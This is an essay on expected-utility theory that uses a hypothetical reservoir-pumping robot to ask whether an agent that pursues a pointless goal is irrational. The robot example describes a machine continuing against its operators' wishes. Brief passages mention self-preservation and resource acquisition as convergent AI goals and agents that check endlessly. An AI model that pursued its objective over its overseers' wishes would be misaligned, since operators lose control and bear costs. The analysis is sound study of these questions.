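# Pursuing a goal that has lost its point: what expected-utility theory can and cannot call irrational

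## What is a goal in expected-utility theory, and how can it lose its point?

Expected-utility theory is an account of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is usually a person, but may be a machine, that can weigh options and act on the result. Under the theory, the agent should choose the available act whose possible outcomes are best on average, by its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking suitable means to one's ends.

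An agent can keep pursuing a goal after the reason for having it has gone. Suppose a robot pumps river water into a town's reservoir. The ground under the town turns out to be contaminated, the authorities evacuate everyone permanently, and the robot keeps pumping. Something has clearly gone wrong, but it is less clear that the robot has made a mistake in reasoning. To decide, we need to know what the robot's goal was, and in expected-utility theory a goal is only a pattern in what the agent prefers.

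### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

A preference is always a comparison, in which the agent ranks one option above another or ranks the two equally. The theory distinguishes acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are facts outside her control that help determine the outcome, and outcomes are the ways things might turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Her acts are taking it and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are being dry with her hands free, being dry but carrying an umbrella, and being wet.

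The expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility, a number representing its place in the agent's preferences. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 and the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry with the umbrella, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

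(Theorists disagree about how to read "given that the agent performs the act". Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The two come apart in contrived cases where someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance, and agree in cases like the umbrella.)

The order of the utilities alone does not determine whether she should take the umbrella. If the three numbers are 8, 4 and 2 instead, dry and free still comes first and wet still comes last. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The two sets of numbers must describe two walkers with different attitudes to taking risks between the outcomes, and the theory's central theorem deals with such attitudes.

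### The four axioms and what they prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences would have to be like for someone to describe the agent as maximising expected utility. They considered preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Their four conditions, in the plain sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them, are these:

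- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as having B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, at the same odds, with the same third option C. Whatever two gambles have in common drops out of the comparison.

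The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem because it shows that one structure (numbers and their averages) can represent another (a ranking).

Utilities can be constructed from an agent's preferences among gambles. Her worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and her best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. For the walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella is halfway up this scale, so she would swap it for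 any such gamble with more than a one-half chance of walking dry and free. For the walker with utilities 8, 4 and 2, it is a third of the way up, so any chance above one-third is enough. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of walking dry and free, so the first walker prefers to carry it and the second prefers to leave it.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, changes none of its choices. Utilities therefore do not measure how much an outcome matters in absolute terms, or whether one agent cares more about its best outcome than another does about its own.

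Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but outside games of chance they seldom are. A robot that has lost contact with its operators, for example, has to estimate for itself the probability that the town still has people in it. The statistician Leonard Savage covered such cases in 1954. He derived both a utility function and a probability function from a longer list of axioms about preferences among acts. Theorists usually interpret these functions as the agent's desires and its beliefs.

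Each of the axioms is open to dispute. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument, which says that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it where it started. Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers think a rational agent need not have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. They ask only that the agent could fill such gaps without breaking the other axioms.

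In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a case that challenges independence. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. One option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket, and the other pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure 2,400. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the 2,500-dollar prize. The switch violates independence, since the change was the same for both options, yet the people who make it do not seem unreasonable. Completeness, transitivity and independence all restrict how preferences fit together, but not what the preferences are for.

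### Utility describes preferences and does not justify them

Most contemporary decision theorists use utility to measure preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if A has a higher utility than B for some agent, that means only that the agent would rather have A. For Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, by contrast, utility was pleasure or happiness, roughly a quantity of something good that the agent is right to pursue. On the contemporary usage, the preference explains the number. The walker's free hands score 10 because of what she would choose and what she would gamble, so the score cannot justify how much she cares about having her hands free.

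Some theorists hold that utility corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it only as a convenient way to record preferences. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure how good an outcome objectively is, which the formula allows. A strong desire may still be a desire for something worthless, so reading utility as strength of desire does not settle whether the desire is justified. Broome's reading does include a claim about worth, but that claim has to come from an account of what is good, which the four axioms do not contain. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory accordingly calls the subject a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside substantial questions about which desires are appropriate.

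A second gap is that an agent's choices can fit a utility function without the agent having one. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that choices that fit expected-utility maximisation also fit other descriptions, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility. So the theorem lets an observer describe the agent as if it were maximising some function, but does not establish whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that function. For the robot, we can stipulate that its engineers wrote a utility function into it and that it chooses by computing expected utilities from that function.

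### Final goals and instrumental goals

A utility function grades every outcome, whereas a goal in the everyday sense is one thing an agent is trying to bring about. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, ask whether a rational agent must keep its goals. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal as one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Terminal goals are also called final goals or, in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), end goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AGI, a machine with general intelligence, as valuing its final goals in their own right and its instrumental goals only as means.

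The distinction between final and instrumental goals fits fairly naturally into the formula. The agent prefers outcomes for their own sake, so its final goals appear in $U$. It prefers acts for the sake of outcomes, so an instrumental goal has no utility of its own and gets any value it has from changing the probabilities of outcomes. Filling a reservoir can be either kind of goal, and we cannot tell which by looking at the pump.

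In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, there need not be a basic level of ultimate outcomes. The desirability of rain is an average over the ways in which it might rain, and one can keep dividing those ways as finely as one likes. On this version, an interpreter draws the line between final and instrumental goals. Research on AI has also paid more attention to which instrumental goals will arise, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, than to what an instrumental goal is, as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues.

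A sentence such as "its final goal is to fill the reservoir" also doesn't fully specify the utility function. It could mean either that utility rises with every litre or that utility is 1 when the reservoir is full and 0 when it is not. An agent with the second function can achieve its goal by filling the reservoir. An agent with the first can always do better with one more litre, so it never achieves its goal, though it may run out of ways to add to the total.

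### Rationality about means and rationality about ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing or revising one's ends on the basis of reasons. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) illustrates means-rationality with a person who has decided to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all. Whether she made a good decision is a question of ends-rationality, and she could have decided well but still fail completely at means-rationality.

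Philosophers broadly agree that something is wrong with an agent that intends an end, believes it will reach that end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. This failure of means-rationality is narrower than one might expect, because an agent that knows of another route to the end, or can safely form the intention later, is not incoherent. Even when an agent is incoherent in this way, philosophers dispute whether it does something it has reason not to do or only has attitudes that do not fit together.

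That dispute rests on the distinction between what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere and what the agent has reason to do. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the drink then coheres with her beliefs and desires, but she has no reason to mix it on any view on which reasons depend on the actual facts. A robot that has not heard about the evacuation is in the same position.

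The distinction also separates two kinds of theory about ends. Desire-based theories hold that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it most wants, while value-based theories hold that it depends on what is worth achieving, whatever the agent wants. The encyclopedia's test case is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. Pressing the button is coherent, and desire-based theories imply that he ought to press it. A value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not.

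### The reservoir robot

Suppose the engineers could have given the robot any of three utility functions. The first counts litres stored, the second counts residents supplied, and the third assigns 1 to a day that goes as the operators would now want if they knew the facts, and 0 to any other day.

This example covers a single day that begins with an empty reservoir. If the robot pumps, it has a 0.9 probability of storing a million litres, a day's supply for the town's 5,000 residents at 200 litres each, and a 0.1 probability of storing nothing because the intake clogs. If it stops, it certainly stores nothing. After the evacuation there is nobody to supply, and the operators would want the pump off to save electricity. The robot knows all this. The expected utilities are as follows.

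| What the utility function counts | Pump, before | Stop, before | Pump, after | Stop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres stored | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Residents supplied | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the operators would now want | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows use different scales, so 900,000 cannot be compared with 4,500. Only the comparison between pumping and stopping within a row matters. Before the evacuation, pumping scores higher in all three rows, so someone who watched the robot only on ordinary days could not tell which function it had. Its engineers might not have thought much about which function to choose either, since a litre stored was as good as a litre drunk. After the evacuation, pumping still scores higher than stopping on litres, but it ties on residents and scores lower on what the operators would now want.

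### Five cases

A goal loses its point when the reason for having it no longer holds. That reason may be the agent's own or somebody else's, and people also call a goal pointless when nothing about it has changed. The description covers at least five situations, and the verdict on an agent that keeps pursuing the goal depends on the situation.

1. An instrumental goal no longer serves its end. The robot counts residents supplied, and the residents have moved to a camp that the reservoir's pipes do not reach. Supplying them is still possible, by tanker for instance, and the robot still has that as its final goal. Filling the reservoir has stopped contributing to it.

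2. The agent has achieved its final goal, or can no longer achieve it. A robot with the all-or-nothing function has filled the reservoir to the brim, or the river has dried up and no act will ever fill it. The final goal is the same as before, but there is nothing left to do about it. This can coincide with the loss of an instrumental goal: if only people living in the town count as residents, the evacuation makes supplying them impossible and takes the point out of pumping at the same time.

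3. The designer's reason for a final goal is gone. The robot counts litres. Its engineers chose litres because stored water reached people's taps, and now it reaches nobody. That reason was always theirs. It never figured in the robot's utility function, where every litre is worth what it was worth before. This is the case that people usually have in mind when they picture a machine carrying on senselessly, and it is easy to confuse with a robot that wanted to supply the residents and failed to notice that they had left.

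4. Outsiders think a final goal worthless. Imagine that nobody ever lived near the reservoir, and that an eccentric built the robot to store water because she likes the thought of a great deal of water in one place. Her neighbours consider this absurd. No reason has lapsed here, because the goal has as much behind it as it ever had. The neighbours just do not share it.

5. The agent itself judges its goal worthless. Give the litre-counting robot the ability to assess its own objective, and let it conclude that water in an empty town is worth nothing, while it goes on pumping. What one makes of this depends on what a preference is. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as on the revealed-preference view popular among economists, the pumping shows that the robot still prefers more litres, and its low opinion of them is a separate matter. If preferences are judgments about which option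 is more desirable, which is how most philosophers and decision theorists understand them, then either the robot's preferences have already changed and its behaviour has not caught up, or it holds two judgments that conflict.

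## When does the theory say that an agent should stop?

An agent that knows its final goal can work out when to give up an instrumental goal. For example, a robot that fills the reservoir only to supply residents can tell when to stop filling it. But a robot that has achieved its final goal, or can no longer achieve it, has no further goal to help it decide whether to stop, and expected-utility theory gives little basis for calling it irrational to carry on.

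### When filling the reservoir stops paying

Suppose that supplying the residents is worth 100 to the robot, and that filling the reservoir costs it 5 in electricity and wear, which its utility function counts. Let $p$ be the probability that anyone remains in the town. If someone remains, filling supplies them. If nobody does, filling achieves nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and

$$EU(\text{fill}) = 100p - 5$$

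Filling is worthwhile only if $100p$ exceeds 5, so $p$ must be above 0.05. On an ordinary day $p$ is close to 1 and filling is worth about 95. If the robot learns of the evacuation and $p$ falls to 0.01, filling is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and persisting is irrational. The robot is doing worse by its own standards, so we can call it irrational without an outside opinion about the value of water in an empty town.

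The threshold is low because this robot values supplying people far more than it values electricity. At $p$ = 0.06 the town is almost certainly empty, but filling is still worth 1, so the robot should carry on. Seeing a machine pursue a goal that has probably lost its point is therefore not enough to conclude that the machine has made a mistake.

The threshold also depends on what else the robot could do. Suppose the residents either all stayed or all moved to the camp, and the robot can take a tanker to wherever they are at a cost of 30. The tanker is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and filling beats it only if $p$ is above 0.75. At $p$ = 0.5, filling is worth 45, which is much better than doing nothing but still the wrong choice. The robot therefore has to compare filling with its other options as well as ask whether the reservoir still serves its purpose.

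Whether the robot is irrational can depend on whose probability $p$ is. A robot that hasn't heard about the evacuation may put $p$ at 0.99, which makes filling worth 94. It is mistaken about the town but not irrational. A robot that received the evacuation notice and ignored it is harder to judge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the probabilities in the formula can be the agent's actual degrees of belief or the ones that the evidence warrants. On the first reading, the robot chooses correctly given a bad belief. On the second, the choice itself is irrational because the evidence warrants a $p$ near 0.01, whatever the robot believes.

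### Costs already sunk

Suppose the robot has already spent 500 on filling the reservoir and cannot recover any of it. With $p$ at 0.01, the project's total is −504 if the robot keeps filling and −500 if it stops, so filling is still worse by 4. The 500 is included in both totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its size.

By the same arithmetic, the robot should sometimes continue a project that it should never have started. At $p$ = 0.5, filling brings the total to −455 and stopping leaves it at −500, so the project loses either way but loses less if the robot continues.

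Economists call an unrecoverable past cost a sunk cost, and the standard view is that letting one influence a decision is a fallacy. Steele (1996) derives this view from opportunity cost, which is whatever an agent gives up by taking an action. An agent can only give up what is still available, so only avoidable future costs should count.

People often take past costs into account when deciding whether to stop. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Doody describes someone who bought a non-refundable opera ticket for 100 dollars and on the night would rather stay at home. She would stay at home if she had found the ticket in the street, but because she paid for it, she feels she ought to go. On Doody's definition, she honours sunk costs if she goes but would have stayed at home had she not paid, all else being equal.

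Sunk costs can also lead people to quit. In a case that Doody supports with experiments by Chip Heath, someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, and then the market falls. Renovating would now lose less than selling the house as it stands, but people feel pressure to sell. They would finish the renovation if the house had been a gift. This is the opposite of the opera-goer's mistake, and the robot would make it too if it stopped at $p$ = 0.5 because the project as a whole was a net loss.

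A past cost can still be evidence. *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020), a summary of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's work on the subject, gives the example of someone training to be a doctor, whose years of study help to predict whether she will qualify. Defenders of the standard view accept this, because the years of study matter only as evidence about the future.

*Mnemonomics*, by Baliga and Ely, builds a theory of the sunk-cost fallacy on the same idea. Their decision-maker has limited memory and may forget why he began a project, so the amount he has spent gives him information about its likely profits. A robot that had lost its records could reason the same way. If it found that it had once thought the job worth 500, it might raise $p$ from 0.01 to 0.06, which would raise the expected value of filling from −4 to +1. A robot that remembers the evacuation gets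 no such information from the 500.

### Acting for the sake of the past

Kelly (2004), in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, defends the stronger claim that past costs can matter to an agent's choice even when she can learn nothing about the future from them. He imagines an agent who can already foresee how each of her actions will turn out.

Kelly's reason is that people may care whether past efforts were in vain. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he considers a valuable project that others worked on and can no longer complete. Someone who finishes it redeems the others' efforts, in his term, because those efforts now help to bring about what the others were working for. An agent who cares about this might choose a redemptive act over one with a slightly better outcome in other respects, and she would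 need to know the past costs to tell which act was redemptive.

How much would this help the robot? Suppose the 500 was the labour of engineers who died before the reservoir opened, and give the robot's utility function an extra amount $r$ for making their work worthwhile. Pumping redeems the work only if somebody gets the water, so the expected utility of filling becomes

$$EU(\text{fill}) = p(100 + r) - 5$$

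With $r$ = 100, the threshold for $p$ drops from 0.05 to 0.025. At $p$ = 0.01, the robot would need an $r$ of more than 400 to justify carrying on, and if the town is certainly empty, no value of $r$ is enough. Kelly's defence therefore gives an agent a reason to try harder only while success is still possible, because after that nothing the agent does will redeem the earlier work.

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, replies that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is Tony Clark, a baseball player whom the Boston Red Sox kept playing long after he had shown that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Nobody thinks that signing him was a sacrifice the team had to honour. Weatherson is also unimpressed by Kelly's passing point that a reputation for honouring sunk costs can be useful. He compares it to winning a game of Chicken by throwing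 the steering wheel out of the window, which works until circumstances change. In any case, a reputation is a future benefit, so an agent who honours sunk costs to protect one is not acting for the sake of the past.

Doody's defence starts from a different desire. In his terms, a person suffers "diachronic misfortune" when her choices over time lead to an outcome that she likes less than one she could have had by choosing differently. Anyone who makes a sensible bet and loses has suffered it. The opera-goer who stays at home has plainly suffered it, since she could have stayed at home and kept her 100 dollars. If she goes, she can tell others, and herself, that she wanted an evening at the opera all along. Doody proposes that people feel the pull of sunk costs when carrying on would let them tell a plausible story in which they have not suffered diachronic misfortune, and giving up would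 not.

This explains why people sometimes don't feel the pull. Doody imagines a camper who rents an expensive raincoat and then has a cloudless trip. She feels no pressure to wear it, because everyone can see that it isn't raining and wearing it would only draw attention to the wasted rental. Someone whom a ticket clerk mistakenly gives an opera ticket in her change has also lost 100 dollars, but she never chose the opera, so she has no past choice to justify by going.

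Some evidence supports this account. Doody cites several studies in which people were more inclined to honour sunk costs when they felt personally responsible for a bad initial decision. In others, the effect shrank when the experimenters made clear that investing more would be worse than never having invested. He calls the evidence suggestive but far from conclusive, since rival theories can explain many of the same results.

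Even if Doody is right about people, his account gives a robot little reason to keep pumping water for an empty town. Everyone can see that the town was evacuated, just as everyone can see the sunshine in the camper's case. Pumping would therefore hide nothing, unless observers could believe that the robot had always valued full reservoirs for their own sake.

### Do the defences correct the theory?

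Both defences keep the expected-utility formula and add something to the utility function. Kelly's agent prefers outcomes in which its earlier work achieved something, and Doody's agent prefers to have a good story to tell. Expected-utility theory then recommends the acts that satisfy those preferences.

Expected-utility theory has always allowed outcomes to include everything that matters to the agent. When a rational-looking choice seems to violate the theory, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recommends checking first whether the outcomes have been described this fully. Someone who gambles on a 99 per cent chance of at least 1,000 pounds and gets nothing may also feel very frustrated, and if she minds the frustration, it belongs in the outcome. Doody applies the same reasoning to the opera-goer. Going after paying for the ticket and going after finding it are different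 outcomes to her, so she need not be acting against her preferences.

The 500 dropped out of the robot's calculation only because its utility function subtracted the same amount from every outcome. That was an assumption about what the robot cares about, not a requirement of the four axioms. Doody points out that honouring sunk costs seems to violate separability, a further condition that requires an agent partway through a series of choices to choose as she would if the series began there. But separability is not one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and someone who cares about redeeming past work has an obvious reason to reject it.

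So the defences correct the textbook rule without changing expected-utility theory. Doody more or less accepts this. He writes that the business textbooks are right about someone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible, and that honouring sunk costs becomes rational only if that person also wants a flattering life story.

An obvious objection is that acting on an added desire doesn't count as honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, going to the opera would be sensible, but not because of what the tickets cost. Doody answers that his case differs because staying at home after paying for the ticket always reveals the misfortune, whereas tickets explode only in a strange world. He also adopts a dilemma from Kelly. If honouring sunk costs includes acting on such desires, it can be rational. If it excludes them, the standard examples, such as continuing the Vietnam War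 so that the dead would not have died in vain, no longer count as examples of the fallacy. One can still think it monstrous to sacrifice future lives to redeem past ones, but that is an objection to what someone values.

Kelly's argument depends on the theory's tolerance of such preferences. According to the 2020 summary, he holds that "no particular preference can be intrinsically irrational", and that even if some were, it is unclear why a preference for redemption would be among them. Doody tries to go further. He argues that people who hid their failures made more attractive partners, so social evolution left us wanting a good story for its own sake, much as we want sweet things. This may show that the desire is normal for people, but it is weaker as a reason for anyone to have it.

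The defence makes accusations of irrationality easy to escape. Doody himself remarks that one can invent a desire to rationalise any bizarre behaviour. An observer therefore needs to know what an agent cares about before calling its persistence irrational. If the robot's utility function has no term for redemption or reputation, pumping at $p$ = 0.01 because of the 500 is a mistake.

Other philosophers and psychologists have tried to avoid adding an arbitrary desire. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment isn't sunk while we can still change what it contributes to our excellence as agents who pursue goals over time. That is a claim about what is good for a person, which expected-utility theory cannot supply.

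Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie dispute one of the axioms in their paper *Choices without preferences*. According to the business school IESE, they suggest that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and that sticking with a choice can then be rational because it keeps their behaviour consistent. This could excuse someone who can't rank two careers and stays in the one she started. The argument doesn't apply to the robot, because its utility function ranks filling below stopping.

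### Habits that outlive their ends

An agent may also keep pursuing an instrumental goal without weighing anything, past or future. For example, it may have once worked out that filling the reservoir served the residents, and have filled it as a routine ever since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, uses the term "lost purposes" for goals that are pursued in this way, without regard to the reasons for adopting them.

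An act's expected utility does not depend on how the agent came to perform it. At $p$ = 0.01, pumping out of habit has an expected utility of −4, just as it would if the robot had deliberated and miscalculated. Having such habits may still be sensible for an agent that loses utility by stopping to think. Doody similarly concludes that if someone wants a thing as a means and still wants it where it no longer serves the end, the desire is unreasonable at least in those cases.

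But a desire can outlive its original function and become a desire for the thing itself. In Doody's example, humans probably came to like sweet food because sugar supplied calories, and many of us now enjoy the taste of artificial sweeteners even though we know they supply almost none. If years of pumping had somehow left the robot wanting a full reservoir for its own sake, the figure of −4 would no longer apply, because it counted filling only as a means.

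The robot with a mere habit, by contrast, has a reason to stop as soon as it does the calculation.

### A final goal achieved or out of reach

The robot with the all-or-nothing function assigns 1 to a full reservoir and 0 to anything else. Suppose the reservoir is full and will stay full whatever the robot does, and the robot is certain of this. Running the pump and switching it off then both have an expected utility of 1. If instead the river has dried up for good and the reservoir can never be full, every act has an expected utility of 0.

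In both situations, all the robot's acts tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent may choose any of the acts that tie for first place. So the robot may stop, or it may keep running the pump for the next hundred years, even though the tank is full or the riverbed is dry. None of these acts is irrational, because none is worse than any other by the robot's own standards.

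People usually have reason to stop working for a goal once they have achieved it, because effort is tiring and they have other things to do. Those reasons depend on wanting something besides the goal, which the robot does not. If its utility function subtracted even 0.001 for running the pump, stopping would be worth 1 and pumping 0.999 when the reservoir was full. When the river was dry, stopping would be worth 0 and pumping −0.001. Stopping would then be the only rational choice in both cases.

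### Endless checking

The tie also depends on certainty, which is hard to come by. Say that the gauge reads full, but the robot puts a probability of 0.01 on the reservoir being slightly short. It can check the depth and top the water up if necessary. Each check catches and corrects a shortfall half the time, independently of the others. If the robot makes $n$ checks, the probability that the reservoir is still short afterwards is 0.01 divided by $2^n$. If checking costs nothing, then

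$$EU(n) = 1 - \frac{0.01}{2^n}$$

This rises with every check and never reaches 1, so however many checks the robot has planned, one more would be better. If the robot can go on forever, and only the reservoir's eventual state counts, then endless checking has an expected utility of 1, more than any plan that stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed agents of this kind, which are never certain that they have succeeded and so always have something left to do.

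Now let each check cost $c$, on the same scale as the utility of a full reservoir:

$$EU(n) = 1 - \frac{0.01}{2^n} - cn$$

The $n$th check adds $0.01/2^n$ and subtracts $c$, so it is worth making only while $0.01/2^n$ is larger than $c$. The table shows the results for $c = 0.001$. For simplicity, the robot makes every planned check even if an early one finds a shortfall.

| Checks | Chance still short | Expected utility, free checks | Expected utility, checks cost 0.001 |
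|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.99875 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.000625 | 0.999375 | 0.995375 |

If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the robot should check three times and then stop, leaving a chance of about one in 800 that the reservoir is short. A fourth check would halve that chance, but the improvement is worth less than 0.001. Even if each check reduced utility by only 0.000001, the robot would stop after thirteen checks, because each check halves the gain from the next. Where doubt shrinks more slowly, a small reduction in utility per check might allow a very long run of checks.

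The calculation is similar for a goal that seems out of reach. If the river has almost certainly dried up, but another day of pumping has a one-in-a-million chance of filling the reservoir, a robot should keep pumping if doing so doesn't lower its utility. If each day of pumping lowers its utility by a thousandth of the value of a full reservoir, it should stop unless the chance rises above one in a thousand.

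In each case, the downside of continuing has to appear in the robot's own utility function. If the function doesn't count the operators' electricity bill or their anger about it, neither gives the robot a reason to switch off the pump.

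## Why can the theory not condemn a final goal as pointless?

The litre-counting robot in the evacuated town knows that the residents have gone, but pumping still gets it more of what it ranks highest. If the robot is making a mistake, the mistake must be in the goal itself, and no final goal, considered on its own, can violate the requirements of expected-utility theory.

### From the axioms to the verdict

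The argument for that claim runs as follows.

1. By the theory's standard, an agent is irrational only if its preferences break an axiom or it chooses one act when another has a higher expected utility.
2. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together, whatever the preferences are about.
3. The robot's preferences satisfy the axioms, whether or not anyone lives in the town.
4. Pumping has a higher expected utility for the robot than stopping.
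5. So the robot is not irrational to pump.

We can check that the robot satisfies the axioms without referring to the town. The robot ranks outcomes by litres stored, and gambles by the average number of litres they would yield. This ranking is complete because, of any two amounts of water, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. Continuity also holds. For example, the robot is indifferent between 600,000 litres for certain and a 0.6 chance of a million litres with a 0.4 chance of none. So does independence. For example, if we mix two options worth 900,000 and 500,000 litres at even odds with a third worth 200,000, the mixtures are worth 550,000 and 350,000, so the robot still prefers the one containing the better option.

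A second robot might count litres only while somebody lives in the town. It would value a million litres at a million before the evacuation and at nothing afterwards, so it would then stop pumping if running the pump had any disutility. Its engineers would much prefer this robot, but it is no more coherent than the first, since both assign a number to every outcome and rank gambles by the average. A robot that counts every litre as a loss and drains the reservoir even in a heatwave is equally coherent, because it does the same. If the numbers in any utility function are shuffled among the outcomes, the result satisfies the axioms just as well, so the axioms cannot separate sensible goals from pointless ones.

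If the litre-counting robot switched off its pump because pumping had lost its point, but still ranked more litres above fewer, it would be choosing the act with the lower expected utility. Stopping would therefore even be irrational by the theory's standard.

Philosophers associate this view of ends with David Hume. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes the passage in which Hume writes that he could prefer the end of the world to "the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgment, and even then the fault is in the judgment. The litre-counting robot has no false belief about the town, so its desire for more water is not unreasonable by Hume's test. Hume adds that it is also not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's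 lesser good. This seems to excuse even a robot that judges its goal worthless and goes on pumping.

John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two versions of the Humean view. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but holds that some combinations are irrational, either because a preference about means does not fit a preference about ends or because the preferences are inconsistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes the usual axiomatic theories as a formal statement of the moderate view.

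The standard theory accepts goals whether we would ordinarily think them wise or foolish, virtuous or vicious, as the philosopher Robert Bass writes in his paper *Sunk Costs*. It does not favour selfishness either. The collection *Practical Rationality and Preference* points out that the theory can serve someone who wants to set up just institutions as well as it serves anyone else. But the theory's acceptance of a goal does not show that the goal is worth pursuing.

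### Why nobody can exploit a pointless goal

Philosophers often argue that an agent should obey the axioms because an agent who breaks them can end up paying for something it could have had for free. If having a pointless goal exposed an agent to the same kind of loss, the theory could condemn that goal.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic negotiating a job in 1955. The dean offers three contracts: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank means only slightly less salary. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in salary is large. She starts with the full professorship and swaps it for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again, paying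 the dean 20 dollars for each swap. She now has the contract she started with and 60 dollars less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

*Why MEU?*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a flaw in the argument as it stands. An academic who knew the dean's whole plan would see that the second swap leads back to the full professorship, which she likes less than the assistant post she already holds. She would therefore pay 20 dollars once and then refuse to trade.

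A different series of offers costs her money even if she looks ahead. Suppose the dean tells her that she can pay 20 dollars now and keep the full professorship, or pay nothing and come to a second meeting. There she can take the associate post or go on to a third meeting, where she chooses between full and assistant. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would choose assistant at the third meeting. The second meeting would therefore give her a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So her choice today is between the full professorship less 20 dollars and the associate post, and she pays if the difference in rank is worth more than 20 dollars to her. Yet she could have kept the full professorship for free by going on to the third meeting and choosing it there.

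Her preferences have led her to a plan that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have followed. The money is incidental because, as Gustafsson notes, someone who does not prefer having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

The litre-counting robot cannot be exploited this way. It accepts a swap only if the swap raises the number of litres it expects, so after any series of swaps it expects more litres than it did at the start. No series can therefore return it to its starting point with less. Timing the offers cleverly does not help either if the robot compares whole plans by their expected litres, because it then never picks a plan when another has a higher expected yield.

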